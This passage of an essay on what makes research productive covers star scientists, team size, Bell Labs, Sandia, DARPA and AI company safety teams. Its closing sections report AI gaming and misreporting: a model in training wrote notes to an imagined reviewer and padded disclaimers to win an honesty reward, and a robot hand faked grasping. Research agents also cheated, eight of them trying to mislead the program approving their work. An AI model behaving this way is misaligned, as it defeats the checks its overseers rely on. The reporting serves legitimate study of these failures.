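*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissals with wartime bombing, which destroyed university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists initially reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. This is consistent with the lack of a local peer effect, because departments lost the dismissed scientists' own output while their remaining colleagues' output changed little. The lasting decline suggests that the damaged departments had trouble attracting equally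 good replacements. In an LSE blog post, Waldinger warns that science now relies far more on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, so buildings and machines may matter more today.

In the life sciences, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent researchers who died early and unexpectedly. UC San Diego describes an earlier version of the study as covering 8,220 coauthors, with stars chosen for their funding, citations or membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss depended more on whether they and the star worked on similar ideas than on whether they worked near each other. Two studies of very different events have therefore found that close collaborators matter much more than colleagues who only work nearby.

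A star scientist can also keep other people out of a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after a star died, researchers who had never worked with the star published more in the star's field. Their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Concentrating talent therefore has a real drawback in a small field such as safety research, where a few senior people may review most of the grants and papers.

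### Moving to a better institution

Chandra and Xu (2025), in *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, followed nearly 40,000 life scientists who changed institutions. They estimate that institutions account for 50% to 60% of the variation in output across institutions. A scientist who moves to an institution where the average researcher produces 20% more would therefore be expected to produce about 10% to 12% more. The expected rise would be the full 20% if output depended entirely on the institution, and zero if it depended entirely on the person.

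They attribute around two-thirds of this effect to the presence of stars. An earlier version of the paper, *Where Discovery Happens* (2025), defines stars as the top 5% of researchers at each institution. The size of the local research cluster made no difference, so a productive institution in a small town did as much for its scientists as an equally productive one in New York. Scientists who moved to less productive institutions produced less after the move, so they evidently did not take the benefits with them.

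*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (Yan and Ni, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It covered 11,535 faculty members who moved between American research universities from 2011 to 2020 and more than 200,000 who stayed. About 35% of the moves were to a more prestigious tier of university and 20% to a less prestigious one. On average, the movers' publication output stayed within about 5% of their earlier trend, and even those who moved up showed no lasting gain. The clearest change was a rise of about two percentage points in the share of their collaborators who were new. On this evidence, prestigious universities produce more because they hire people who are already productive.

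Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. Chandra and Xu use papers in 15 leading journals, and a prestigious affiliation might help a paper get into *Cell* or *Nature* without improving the research. Yan and Ni count a much broader range of publications and subtract each person's earlier trend, which is sensible because people often get good offers when their careers are going well. But if a scientist's output would have stopped growing without the move, this method sets the expected output too high and hides a real gain. Neither study supports the idea that simply putting more researchers in the same city helps.

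### Time, freedom and organisation

Scientists might also do better work because their funder gives them more time. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, appoints biomedical researchers for several years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder in the United States, usually pays for a specific project and is less tolerant of failure.

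Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 researchers whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. The HHMI appointments increased researchers' publications by an estimated 39% and their papers in the most-cited 1% by an estimated 96%, though the HHMI researchers also published more flops.

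HHMI gives researchers a lot of money and time and, like ARPA-E's managers, tries to pick the people most likely to succeed. The study can't fully separate the effects of money, time and selection. But the extra flops are hard to explain by better selection alone, and suggest that the researchers took more risks. At Sandia, the new safety department began with only two years of funding, but job security may have had the same effect on its engineers as a long grant has on a biologist.

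To learn which organisations had repeatedly made major discoveries, the historian and sociologist Rogers Hollingsworth and his colleagues studied nearly 300 discoveries in twentieth-century biomedicine in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. They identified the discoveries mainly through major scientific prizes. The most successful organisations tended to be fairly small and free from outside control, with little hierarchy, frequent contact between several fields, and leaders who were good at recruiting. The Rockefeller Institute in New York was the leading example.

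This evidence is weaker than a study of deaths or dismissals, because organisations that differ in size and hierarchy usually differ in wealth and reputation too. SRI's computer science laboratory fits Hollingsworth's description fairly well, but Bell Labs and Sandia were much larger and had several layers of management. Both had small groups that could have worked this way, but someone looking back at almost any successful large organisation could find such a group.

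### Small teams and large ones

Wu, Wang and Evans argued in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017) that small teams more often open new directions, while large teams more often develop existing ideas. Their study, published in final form in *Nature* in 2019, provides some of the best-known evidence on team size. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), it covered 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software, and counted teams of three or fewer as small.

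The argument depends on a disruption index. For a paper F, let N₁ be the number of later papers that cite F but none of the works that F cited. Let N₂ be the number that cite F together with at least one of those works, and N₃ the number that cite those works but not F. Then

D = (N₁ − N₂)/(N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

A high score means that later researchers used F without going back to the work before it. If N₁ is 6, N₂ is 2 and N₃ is 12, the score is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 12), or 0.2.

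Larger teams cite more references, and Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the index penalises them for it. In the example, suppose F had cited a few extra papers. Three of the six papers that cited only F turn out to cite one of the extra papers too, and so do 20 papers that ignore F. The score becomes

(3 − 5)/(3 + 5 + 32) = −0.05

so the index now treats F as a development of earlier work, although the research in it is the same. Huang and Xie analysed 47 million papers. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had similar reference lists, disruption rose with team size instead of falling. They also proposed an index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. It too favoured large teams, and it was better at picking out prize-winning work.

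Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defended the original finding the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, which shows that the new index has a bias of its own. If F has 1,000 citations and one of its references has only 100, at most 100 papers can cite both. The score against that reference therefore can't be lower than (900 − 100)/1000, or 0.8. Most papers cite many obscure works, so the average makes almost every paper look disruptive. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the original index classes as developing earlier work, the new one classes 106 as disruptive.

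Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references. Larger teams' papers were still more likely to be among the 5% with the lowest original scores. This supports part of the original claim, but large teams' papers might also be overrepresented among the most disruptive. Each side has found a real flaw in the other's index, and this evidence is not a sound basis for choosing the size of a safety team. Although it is only one case, SRI fits the original claim, since three people wrote the papers on agreement and eight wrote the 1978 paper on the SIFT computer.

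### The careers behind the safety results

Some laboratories depend on one person. Gilliam's *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs* describes Thomas Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park as a way for Edison to multiply his own output. Few of his assistants had advanced scientific degrees, and they mostly ran experiments he chose. Gilliam thinks the work would probably have stopped without him. None of the main safety results came from a laboratory like that, so it makes sense to ask what their inventors did elsewhere.

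Hamming came to Bell Labs from Los Alamos, where he managed the computers used to build the first atomic bomb, as CIO recounts. Los Alamos had one of the greatest concentrations of scientific talent ever assembled. In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, Hamming recalled that his job was to keep the machines running so that the physicists could get back to their own work, and that he envied them. He spent only about a year at Los Alamos and produced nothing comparable to his codes there. At Bell Labs he devised the seven-bit code within about two years. His ability had presumably changed little, but he now had an unreliable computer of his own to worry about and some time to think about it.

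Hamming also had Shannon nearby. In 1948 Shannon proved that codes could make communication almost free of errors if the sender did not exceed a certain rate, but the proof did not show how to construct them. Hamming's codes fell far short of Shannon's limit, but gave other researchers a starting point. In the same talk, Hamming found it suspicious that he and Shannon had done their work in the same place at the same time, and attributed it to the atmosphere there. This is better evidence that proximity helps than anything in the German data. But proximity mattered less once the idea was in print. Shannon's paper included the seven-bit code as an example, and in 1949 Marcel Golay, who worked for the Army Signal Corps, published a more general set of codes before Hamming's paper appeared.

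Lamport's career is the strongest support for the view that great researchers succeed anywhere. Before joining SRI, he worked at Massachusetts Computer Associates, a small software company, where he wrote what became one of the most cited papers in the field, on ordering events in a network of computers. He left SRI in 1985 for Digital Equipment Corporation, where he developed Paxos, a widely used method for keeping computers in agreement when some stop working. He would probably have been an important computer scientist without NASA's money.

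The agreement result also depended on Shostak and Pease, neither of whom is nearly as well known for other work on fault tolerance. Shostak later co-founded the company that made the Paradox database. Pease did not co-write the 1978 paper, which had eight authors, so a manager picking the obvious team in advance might have left him out. Goldberg recalls that the fault-tolerance programme involved almost every member of the laboratory at some point, which made it easier for the right person to come across the problem.

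The other results give less support to the idea of rare genius. Watson and Mearns, who developed the fault tree at Bell Labs, did not become famous for anything else. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 25 person-years, too much work for even a brilliant individual to finish quickly. Counting only the named inventors also leaves out most of the people involved, including the Army staff whose computer Hamming was trying to fix and the technicians who recorded failures.

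Sandia is the best comparison, because many of the same people worked there before and after the change. Stevens and other engineers had worked on nuclear weapons for years, but they discovered what fire does to a circuit board only after they got their own department and budget. Talent still mattered, since Stevens chose his own staff. The accidents at Palomares and Thule had also given everyone a reason to look harder for dangers. But Sandia did not need to recruit a new generation of scientists. Even Peurifoy, who had once refused to publish Brumleve's report, later led the campaign for safer bombs.

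## How much depended on the period

Six of the seven results in the table of main cases came between 1950 and 1982. Those years were unusual. The American military was buying large amounts of new and unreliable equipment, the federal government spent an exceptional share of national income on research, computing was a young field, and private firms competed less for researchers than they do now. If the results depended on these conditions, an organisation that copied Bell Labs or SRI today would probably get worse results.

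### Federal research spending

Federal spending on research and development peaked as a share of GDP in 1964, at 1.86%. It then paid for 67% of all R&D in the country, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from NCSES, the National Science Foundation's statistics centre. By 2022 it had fallen to 0.63% of GDP and 18% of the total. The share of GDP fell because the economy grew faster than federal R&D spending, which nearly doubled after inflation. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* gives $78 billion for 1964 and an estimated $148 billion for 2024, both in 2017 dollars.

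| Year | Safety work around that time | Federal R&D, % of GDP | Federal R&D, billions of 2017 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Hamming's paper, three years earlier | 0.71 | 21 |
| 1962 | Fault tree report for the Air Force | 1.68 | 64 |
| 1968 | Sandia's safety department | 1.59 | 82 |
| 1975 | Reactor Safety Study; detailed design of SIFT | 1.10 | 67 |
| 1980 | Proof that three computers cannot agree | 1.05 | 76 |
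| 2023 | For comparison | 0.62 | 142 |

The results don't closely track research funding. In 1953, the first year of the data, the government spent about the same share of GDP on research as it does now. SRI did its work for NASA when funding was tight. Federal research spending fell by 20% after inflation between 1966 and 1975, and Defense Department funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). An agency can afford a few theorists even in a bad year, but a test reactor like LOFT depends much more on the total budget.

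The distribution of federal research money changed more than the total did. Companies' share fell from 57% in 1964 to 19% in 2023, while universities' share rose from 8% to 31%. Arrangements like the Air Force's with Bell Labs and Boeing, in which firms that built complicated systems also did research for the government, therefore account for a much smaller part of federal research than they used to.

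Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline* argues against calls to restore the spending levels of the 1960s, because the Cold War and the space race made that peak abnormal. The dates of the safety results support this view. Federal R&D spending has recently stopped growing. Gowder reports a preliminary figure of $194 billion for the 2025 fiscal year, $100 million less than the year before.

### Military customers

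During the Second World War the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid universities and companies to work on radar, medicines and many other military problems. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat argue that parts of OSRD's approach are still useful, especially in a crisis, but caution against generalising from the war.

In a 2023 article in the American Economic Review, Gross and Sampat found that inventors in the places where OSRD's contractors worked went on to patent more in the technologies OSRD had supported, and that these places gained high-tech firms and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, although OSRD closed soon after the war. Gross and Sampat think the first contracts attracted people and companies, who then attracted others. OSRD favoured strong research centres, some of which might have grown anyway. Still, a laboratory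 manager in 1955 could hire people trained on wartime projects, which someone copying that manager's methods today can't do.

The military remained the main customer after the war. Before 1960 the government provided roughly three-quarters of the money for computing, and in the 1950s the Defense Department paid for about a quarter of Bell Labs' research on transistors. In 1955 the Livermore weapons laboratory commissioned a supercomputer, which pushed bidders to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes. Military buyers especially helped to improve reliability because they would pay for it before ordinary customers could.

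Military demand continued after the period. Between 1976 and 1995 the Defense Department still supplied about 60% of federal research funding in computer science, according to the National Academies, and DARPA started HACMS in 2012. But the Pentagon is no longer the dominant buyer. In 1957 a manufacturer that failed an AGREE test lost access to a large part of the market for advanced electronics, whereas most chip and software companies today could survive without military sales.

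### Easier problems and fewer rival employers

Hamming worked out his codes in spare moments, and Golay independently published a more general set within a few years. When two people find the same thing at about the same time, others could probably have found it too. Six decades later, the proof of the seL4 kernel took 25 person-years.

Economists have tried to measure whether research is getting harder. Knott and Vinokurova (2021), in *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity*, cite one estimate that firms' research productivity falls by 1.4% a year and another that it falls by 5%. Over 40 years, the first would leave a firm with

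0.986⁴⁰ ≈ 0.57

or 57% of its original productivity, and the second with only 13%. The estimates are far apart, and both depend on revenue, which says little about whether a theorem was hard to prove. They also describe whole companies, most of which work on mature products. Computers were thirty years old when SRI began to study faulty clocks, but almost nobody had thought about that problem before. Researchers get easy first results when a problem is new, and new technologies keep creating new problems.

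Competition for staff has changed more clearly. In 1964 the federal government spent $2.16 on research for every dollar businesses spent, but by 2022 it spent only 24 cents. According to Slashdot's summary of a 2026 article, Bell Labs manager Mervin Kelly hired the brightest people in a decade when most executives and universities had no money. Scientists at Bell Labs also did not have to teach or apply for grants, and almost none lost their jobs.

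It is hard to tell how much researchers' long stays with one employer mattered for safety. Lamport left SRI for a computer manufacturer and Shostak left for a start-up, but only after they had proved their results. Sandia's engineers stayed for decades, and some were still there to argue about the refits. An employer that loses its best people every two or three years could probably still produce a theorem, but it would find a twenty-year campaign to replace old bombs much harder.

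### Why large companies did less science

Businesses now spend far more on research and development as a share of GDP than in 1964, but large companies do less science. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) found that company scientists in a range of industries published less and less between 1980 and 2006. The value of companies' scientific research also fell, while the value of their patents held steady. Neither changes in publication habits nor any decline in the usefulness of science seemed to explain this. The decline went together with globalisation and with companies narrowing their range of businesses, which leaves them with fewer uses for an unexpected discovery.

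*The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) argues that in the 1930s a big company that wanted to grow often had to do its own research, because antitrust law limited its ability to buy competitors and universities had little to offer. Universities later expanded, and companies began to leave research to them and concentrate on development. Arora and colleagues think society lost something in the process, because the old laboratories combined many disciplines on a scale that start-ups and university licensing offices can't match.

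They have some evidence for this. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (2025) reports that patents now cite novel science less often, and that the drop is correlated with large firms' withdrawal from science, though something else could have caused both trends. The new division of labour can also work very well, as it did for the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, an example Arora and Belenzon (2023) give themselves. University researchers did some of the foundational work, start-ups developed ways to deliver the vaccine, and Pfizer handled testing and production. But governments were waiting to buy the vaccines, and a safety finding rarely has a buyer waiting.

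For safety research, the main loss may be access to failure records like the ones Toy used to break down telephone exchange downtime. A university would have had to ask a telephone company for them.

### Bell Labs after 1984

The break-up of AT&T on 1 January 1984 separated Bell Labs from the local telephone companies whose customers had funded it. If monopoly revenue explained the lab's success, its research should have suffered quickly.

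At first very little changed. In 1991 the research area at Bell Labs had about 1,200 scientists, the same number as seven years earlier, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Reorganizes Research for More Competitive Environment* (1991). It had about 10% of the total budget, which had grown from $1.6 billion in 1981 to $2.9 billion. The important change came in July 1990, when the head of research, Arno Penzias, told the staff that the era of university-style research was over. Each laboratory director became a contact for one of the company's business units. Managers planned to shift research from 60% physical science and 40% software to 40% physical science and 60% software within about five years.

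The collapse came later still. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* counts about 600 researchers, half as many as in 1999, which implies about 1,200 researchers fifteen years after the break-up. Around 2000, MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* described a "remarkable resurgence". Then the market for telecommunications equipment crashed. By August 2008, only four scientists remained in the fundamental physics department, according to Laser Focus World's *Staff says Bell Labs has ended basic physics research* (2008).

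Researchers there also kept producing work relevant to reliability. In 1991 Gerard Holzmann released Spin, a program that searches the design of a concurrent system for errors, and NASA later used it on spacecraft software. In 1995 Peter Shor published the first error-correcting code for quantum computers. Both did this work without the support of a telephone monopoly, though they benefited from a laboratory that one had built.

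In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) measured the break-up's effect on patents by comparing technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%) in Bell's technologies than the comparison predicts, or about 1,065 extra. Watzinger and Schnitzer also used a weighted mix of other companies to estimate how many patents Bell itself would have filed without the break-up. Bell's patenting fell by 24% relative to this estimate, or about 107 patents a year, but its number of important patents did not fall.

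The 1956 decree had opened Bell's patents but had no effect on innovation in telecommunications. This time competitors also gained customers, as the share of equipment that the Bell companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The contrast suggests that being able to sell to the Bell companies mattered more to rivals than being able to use Bell's inventions.

Patents are a poor measure of reliability, and the record on reliability is mixed. In January 1990 a software error spread through AT&T's own long-distance switches and blocked about half of its calls for nine hours. In the summer of 1991, faulty signalling software from an outside supplier cut off millions of customers of the newly independent local companies. The Federal Communications Commission then required telephone companies to report large outages, which one company had previously recorded internally.

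The comparison doesn't control for many other changes between 1984 and 2008. Software replaced much of the hardware that Bell Labs' physicists had worked on, telephone companies faced new competitors, and AT&T split again in 1996. The most informative part is the delay before the decline. Bell Labs had good staff and a large budget, and it kept going for years without the monopoly, but it had no protection when its parent company ran into trouble.

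### DARPA and the Mansfield Amendment

DARPA's terms changed in a similar way. In *Public Law 91-121*, enacted on 19 November 1969, Congress barred the Defense Department from spending that year's money on research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The clause became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield.

The law's immediate effect was small. *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the Army, Navy and Air Force rejected 434 of about 6,600 projects. The rejected projects still receiving money that year accounted for about 2% of the research budget. DARPA, then called ARPA, interpreted the law broadly and rejected none. The Defense Department had given no guidance, so decisions were inconsistent. Navy reviewers first rejected five of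 200 physics projects and then 47. The Air Force dropped a flight-safety study of collisions between birds and aircraft, although the subject was relevant to its own operations.

Congress relaxed the test within eleven months. *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only that the Secretary of Defense judge a project to have a "potential relationship" to a military function.

The National Research Council nevertheless thinks that the amendment, and the political mood behind it, shortened the time horizons of defence research for years. George Heilmeier, who came from industry and ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, emphasized applications more. One program manager remembered "tremendous pressure" to produce things that looked useful soon. Yet in the same decade, Robert Kahn of DARPA and Vinton Cerf developed the basic protocols of the internet. Their work applied earlier research, so a sponsor with shorter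 horizons could still benefit greatly from ideas that a more patient sponsor had already funded.

Too much else changed at the same time for this to be a clean test. The Vietnam War squeezed the research budget, and computing had grown from a speculative field into an established one that needed administrators more than advocates. Procurement rules tightened later. Managers had once contacted researchers they knew, but the Good Science Project describes a requirement in the 1980s to advertise contracts above $10,000 and wait thirty days for bids. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* describes another upheaval at DARPA between 2001 and 2008, which computer scientists protested. HACMS began only four years after that period.

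A test of military relevance may not do much harm to safety research. In 1970 the Army rejected a mathematics project it had supported for fifteen years. Twelve years later its research office co-sponsored "The Byzantine Generals Problem", which was also mathematics, but whose authors could explain its relevance to missile defence. Researchers who study failures can usually name a system that might fail, though the bird study shows that even this doesn't always protect them.

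### Accidents and reform

A period can also be favourable because something has just gone wrong. Several of the reforms in this history followed an accident or a run of failures:

| What went wrong | New mandate | Later result | Failure to mandate | Mandate to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime electronics, to 1945 | Defense Department reliability group, 1950 | AGREE report, 1957 | 5 years | 7 years |
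| Palomares, 1966; Thule, 1968 | Walske criteria and Sandia's safety department, 1968 | First bomb with the new safety design, 1977 | 2 years; 2 months | 9 years |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO, 1979 | About one automatic shutdown per plant a year, late 1990s | 9 months | Nearly 20 years |
| Morris worm, 1988 | CERT, 1988 | 45-day limit before publishing software flaws, 2000 | Weeks | 12 years |

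After a dramatic accident, officials acted within about two years, but results took much longer. Sandia's group had its basic idea by mid-1969, so it spent most of its nine years getting the idea into a bomb.

Sandia's design is also the only clear case in this table of a new principle. AGREE mainly standardised measurement and testing, while INPO and CERT spread knowledge of failures that someone had already seen. After the Challenger accident, NASA returned to a kind of analysis that had existed for about 25 years.

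Most of the new ideas did not come from accidents. Hamming was annoyed by a computer that kept stopping. The Air Force commissioned the study that produced the fault tree because it feared a launch that had never happened. NASA set SIFT's target for a type of airliner that nobody had built. The cases are too few to be sure, but accidents seem to have done more to get known methods into use than to produce new ones.

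Plenty of accidents changed little, including Goldsboro, the Indiana fire and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977. Of the 32 recorded American nuclear weapon accidents from 1950 to 1980, only Palomares and Thule clearly led to a new mandate at Sandia. Accidents were so frequent that timing alone proves very little. If they had occurred at random at that average rate, the chance that any given date fell within a year after one would be

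1 − e^(−32/31) ≈ 0.64

so a reform with no connection to accidents would still have followed one within a year about two times in three. The better evidence is that Howard turned to Brumleve, an existing critic, so soon after Thule.

Publicity abroad probably helped too. The Idaho cooling tests of 1970 suggest that publicity can sometimes lead to reform without an accident, since the AEC changed its rules although nobody had been hurt.

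### Attempts to rebuild Bell Labs

*Rebuild Corporate Research for a Stronger American Future* (Tsao, 2025) proposes new laboratories called "Bell Labs X", where practical problems would inspire fundamental research. A longer version of the plan, whose abstract appears on the blog New Savanna (2025), calls for many such laboratories, run as public-private partnerships, instead of a single large one.

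Some doubt that anyone can recreate the conditions. Distressed Scientists' *The Next Bell Labs* argues that capital and talent are now too widely spread for one laboratory to dominate, and that modern laboratories tend to specialise in one area, such as robotics or biology. TIME's *Like Building Refrigerators* quotes the computer pioneer Jay Forrester, who said in 1995 that science and technology had become a production line, in which anyone who wanted a new idea could hire some people, give them a budget and have fairly good odds of getting it. If Forrester was right, a great laboratory is less necessary than it was in 1948.

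Money is the most obvious obstacle. Telephone bills gave the old laboratory a stable, predictable income. Its engineers first described a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s but didn't begin testing one in Chicago until the late 1970s. A partnership that has to renew its funding every few years would struggle to wait that long. It would also have no telephone network of its own, so unless its partners shared their records, its researchers would know less about real failures than Toy did.

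These objections are weaker for safety research than for physics. Specialisation is not much of a drawback, since Sandia's department and the SIFT group each worked on one kind of system. Both groups were small, so they did not need a huge laboratory of their own.

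## Safety teams inside AI companies

Safety teams inside AI companies can study the systems that their employers train and run. This gives them something like the telephone network that Bell Labs learned from, which a new Bell Labs would lack. OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and Google DeepMind all employ safety researchers. Much of their work is alignment research, which tries to make an AI model do what its developers and users intend. Like Sandia's safety department, these researchers work for the organization that builds what they study.

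Safety teams inside AI companies can study a model months before outsiders do, with more computing power than a university could afford, and their pay is far higher. They can also change the model while the company is still training it. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, and adding too many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version. Outside researchers with the finished model could have described these habits, but they couldn't have changed the training that caused them.

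These advantages matter less for other kinds of research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that in many useful kinds of inquiry, companies like OpenAI "do not retain a comparative advantage". The company gave $7.5 million to a fund that supports outside researchers in fields such as game theory and cryptography. SRI's proof that three computers cannot tolerate a faulty one among them would have been that kind of research.

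### Methods that came out of the companies

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system towards a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A program called a reward model learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a score, r. It assumed that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

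P = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The robot then learned by trial and error to earn high scores, which is called reinforcement learning. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach it a backflip. But because the method rewards whatever looks good to the judge, a robot hand in another experiment that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

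Universities had supplied much of the groundwork. The formula goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and Brad Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas were training software from people's feedback in the late 2000s. Companies scaled up the method and found a use for it. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. It released ChatGPT that November. Companies took about five years to adopt the safety method, and no regulator had to require it because it also made their products better.

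Human judgements are slow to collect. In December 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method that replaces many of them with a written list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the company trains the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers, and its choices replace the human ones in the formula above. Someone still has to choose the principles. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) includes such constitutions among the methods that save time and money by making assumptions about people's values instead of studying people.

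Neither method reveals how a model reaches its answers. Interpretability research tries to find out. Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, x, and any one number usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas. Researchers train a second network to rewrite the list as a sum of patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and for any given text nearly all the strengths f are zero. The patterns with nonzero strengths often correspond to something recognisable. In May 2024 Anthropic described up to 34 million such patterns in one of its commercial models. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. This idea also has origins outside AI companies. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a similar technique to model vision in 1996, and a group of mostly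 independent and nonprofit researchers applied it to small language models in 2023, at about the same time as Anthropic.

Learning from human feedback is the closest to a foundational result, since most language model developers use some version of it. Interpretability research has produced striking demonstrations, but it is harder to show that it helps prevent failures.

### Who publishes safety research

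There are few good counts of AI safety papers by employer. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025, collected partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, to compare safety with ethics, not companies with universities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The two counts use different definitions and periods, but the three companies probably write a small minority of safety papers.

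Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, of whom 70.9% worked in academia. They recruited mainly through one conference, which company staff may be less likely to attend. None of these figures measures influence. A paper about training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may matter more than dozens of papers about small models. Companies also publish a lot of research as blog posts, which a count of papers could miss.

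### AI agents that do safety research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this work. Two of its three authors were at Anthropic. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten known failures of AI models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the user wanted). For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, then five others spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, testing them and sharing the results. Each test retrained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

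Three to five public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests, measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks. With three benchmarks, a method that closed the whole gap on two and did nothing for the third would score (1 × 1 × 0)^(1/3) = 0, while an ordinary average would give it 0.67. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents and rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

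According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a further test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

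For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and passed it after 6.4 hours on average. By then, five agents at about $4 an hour would have cost

5 × 6.4 × $4 = $128

plus the cost of the chips used for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

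The contest favoured the agents. The researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how well the winning method works. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas.

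An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), describes where the agents' ideas came from. Of their methods against sycophancy, 98% followed one published technique. Of those against power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, mostly with an algorithm from Stanford. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from one run, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. One run is weak evidence, but the result fits the other findings. The agents mostly improved on methods that people at universities, nonprofits and other companies had already published.

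Monitoring also caught 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods. In most, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a lucky score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that approved its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result.

### Judging what to work on

Agents can use a benchmark to check whether a method worked, but nothing comparable exists for choosing which problem to spend the next six months on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers rate research proposals, and built a test from 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored clearly higher. The best AI model chose the higher-rated proposal in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model's 60% could be due to chance.

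The human judges agreed only about 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals with one another. The 77% figure covers only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about after discussion, with close calls then removed. The test therefore shows that models are poor at recognising what experienced people prefer, but it doesn't show that those people know which research will succeed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing AI proposals with papers that researchers later published. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature available in 2025. The proposals often covered the same topics as the human papers of 2026 but rarely took the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, marked the AI proposals down most for their chance of success and least for presentation.

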